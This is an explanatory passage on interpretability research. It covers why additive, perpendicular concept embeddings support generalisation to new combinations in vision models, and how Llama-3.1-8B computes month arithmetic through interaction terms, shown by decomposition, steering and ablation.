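Uselis and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect additive structure in a model that handles new combinations of concepts well. They consider concepts with two values each, such as red or blue and square or circle, and train a linear classifier for each concept on only some of the combinations. They require the classifiers to be right about every combination, including unseen ones, and to predict the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. One version of the result permits any set with just over half of the combinations. Another permits small sets containing one starting combination and, for each concept, a combination that differs from it only in that concept. With three concepts, such a set has four of the eight combinations.

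Under these requirements, each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept value, and the steps for different concepts must be perpendicular. The argument goes as follows:

1. When a flat boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin.
2. Because the predictions don't depend on which permitted set was used, every training example must lie exactly on the edge of that margin. A red square and a red circle therefore get the same score for colour.
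3. Changing red to blue then moves every embedding by the same vector, whatever the shape. This makes the embeddings additive.
4. The colour boundary is perpendicular to the colour step. Changing the shape leaves the colour score alone, so the shape step must be perpendicular to the colour step.

The converse also holds in the same setting, so additive embeddings with perpendicular steps are enough for this ideal kind of generalisation.

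Real models only partly fit this description, with a whitened R² of 0.4 to 0.6. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of vision models on sets of images that vary systematically in properties such as shape, size, colour and position. Steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, while steps for different concepts averaged about 0.09 to 0.12. In an untrained network, the average for different concepts was 0.32, so training seems to separate the concepts.

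Models with a higher R² also had better accuracy on new combinations, as measured by classifiers trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on unseen ones. The same link held for many other training set sizes. This result connects additive structure to success on new cases, which an R² for a single direction can't do. It is still a correlation across models, though, and better-trained models could be better at both for some other reason. The R² itself is also not a held-out prediction, since each concept's vectors are averages over all the images that share a value.

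Colour and shape are an easier case than jealousy because a red square is both red and square, while jealousy is a further concept that depends on superiority and relevance. If activations were exactly additive in these two, their projection onto any direction, including the jealousy direction, would be additive too. So if relevance multiplies the effect of superiority inside the model, as Shou and Guan's account suggests, the additive rule must fail at the layers where the projection onto the jealousy direction reflects that multiplication.

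### When the answer is in the interaction

The calendar task that Arora and colleagues studied in September 2026 is an extreme case, because the additive terms can't contain the answer, however much of the variance they explain. Each prompt gives three months, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the answer is $C + (B - A)$, counting around the year. If any two months stay fixed and the other runs through the year, the answer also runs through all twelve months. Averaging over any one of the months therefore removes all information about the answer, and every term in the formula except $h_{ABC}$ comes from such an average.

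Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,728 combinations of months with ten wordings. The model gave the right month 62% of the time and had it among its top three answers 85% of the time. In the middle layers, the model relied on the interaction term between $A$ and $B$, which was organised by the time between the two months. The three-way term became organised by the answer at layers 17 to 18, just as the model began to rely on that term.

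The other two pair terms, which the model hardly used, were also organised by their own time differences. Arora and colleagues found a likely explanation using control prompts that mention three months but ask a simpler question, such as which month the second talk is in. In these prompts, the pair terms accounted for little of the variance but were still organised by time differences. Mentioning months together therefore seems to be enough to produce this structure, even when the model has no reason to compute the difference. The three-way term stayed close to zero.

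Steering gave further evidence that the model uses the time difference. Arora and colleagues replaced the average vector for one length of time with the vector for a length four months longer, for example. If the model gets the difference from this vector, its answer should also move by four months. Steering this way worked best at layers 15 to 17, and steering with the vectors for the answer worked from layer 18 onwards.

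They also tested the computation claim directly by removing the $A$–$B$ interaction at layer 15 and decomposing the later activations again. The three-way term normally grows sharply at layer 18, but after the removal it did not. Later layers therefore depend on the relation between $A$ and $B$ to build the answer, which a decomposition at layer 18 alone could not have shown, however well it fitted.

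The $A$–$B$ term also worked across subjects. Arora and colleagues took it from prompts about hours, such as the gap from two o'clock to five o'clock, and used it to replace the matching term in prompts about months. This generally recovered part of the accuracy lost by removing the term, though how much depended on the model and the pair of subjects. The three-way term transferred less reliably until they fitted a rotation between the two subjects, which they tested on wordings not used in the fit. The shift from the pair term to the three-way term appeared in all seven models they tested, which ranged from 3 to 24 billion parameters.

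The number of prompts in a full factorial design grows quickly, since each extra concept with twelve values multiplies it by twelve. Emotions need far fewer prompts because their ingredients can often be simply present or absent. Five ingredients of jealousy would give 32 combinations. Researchers could fit the additive rule on 24 of them, predict the activations for the other eight, and remove the interaction terms to see whether the model's jealousy ratings change.
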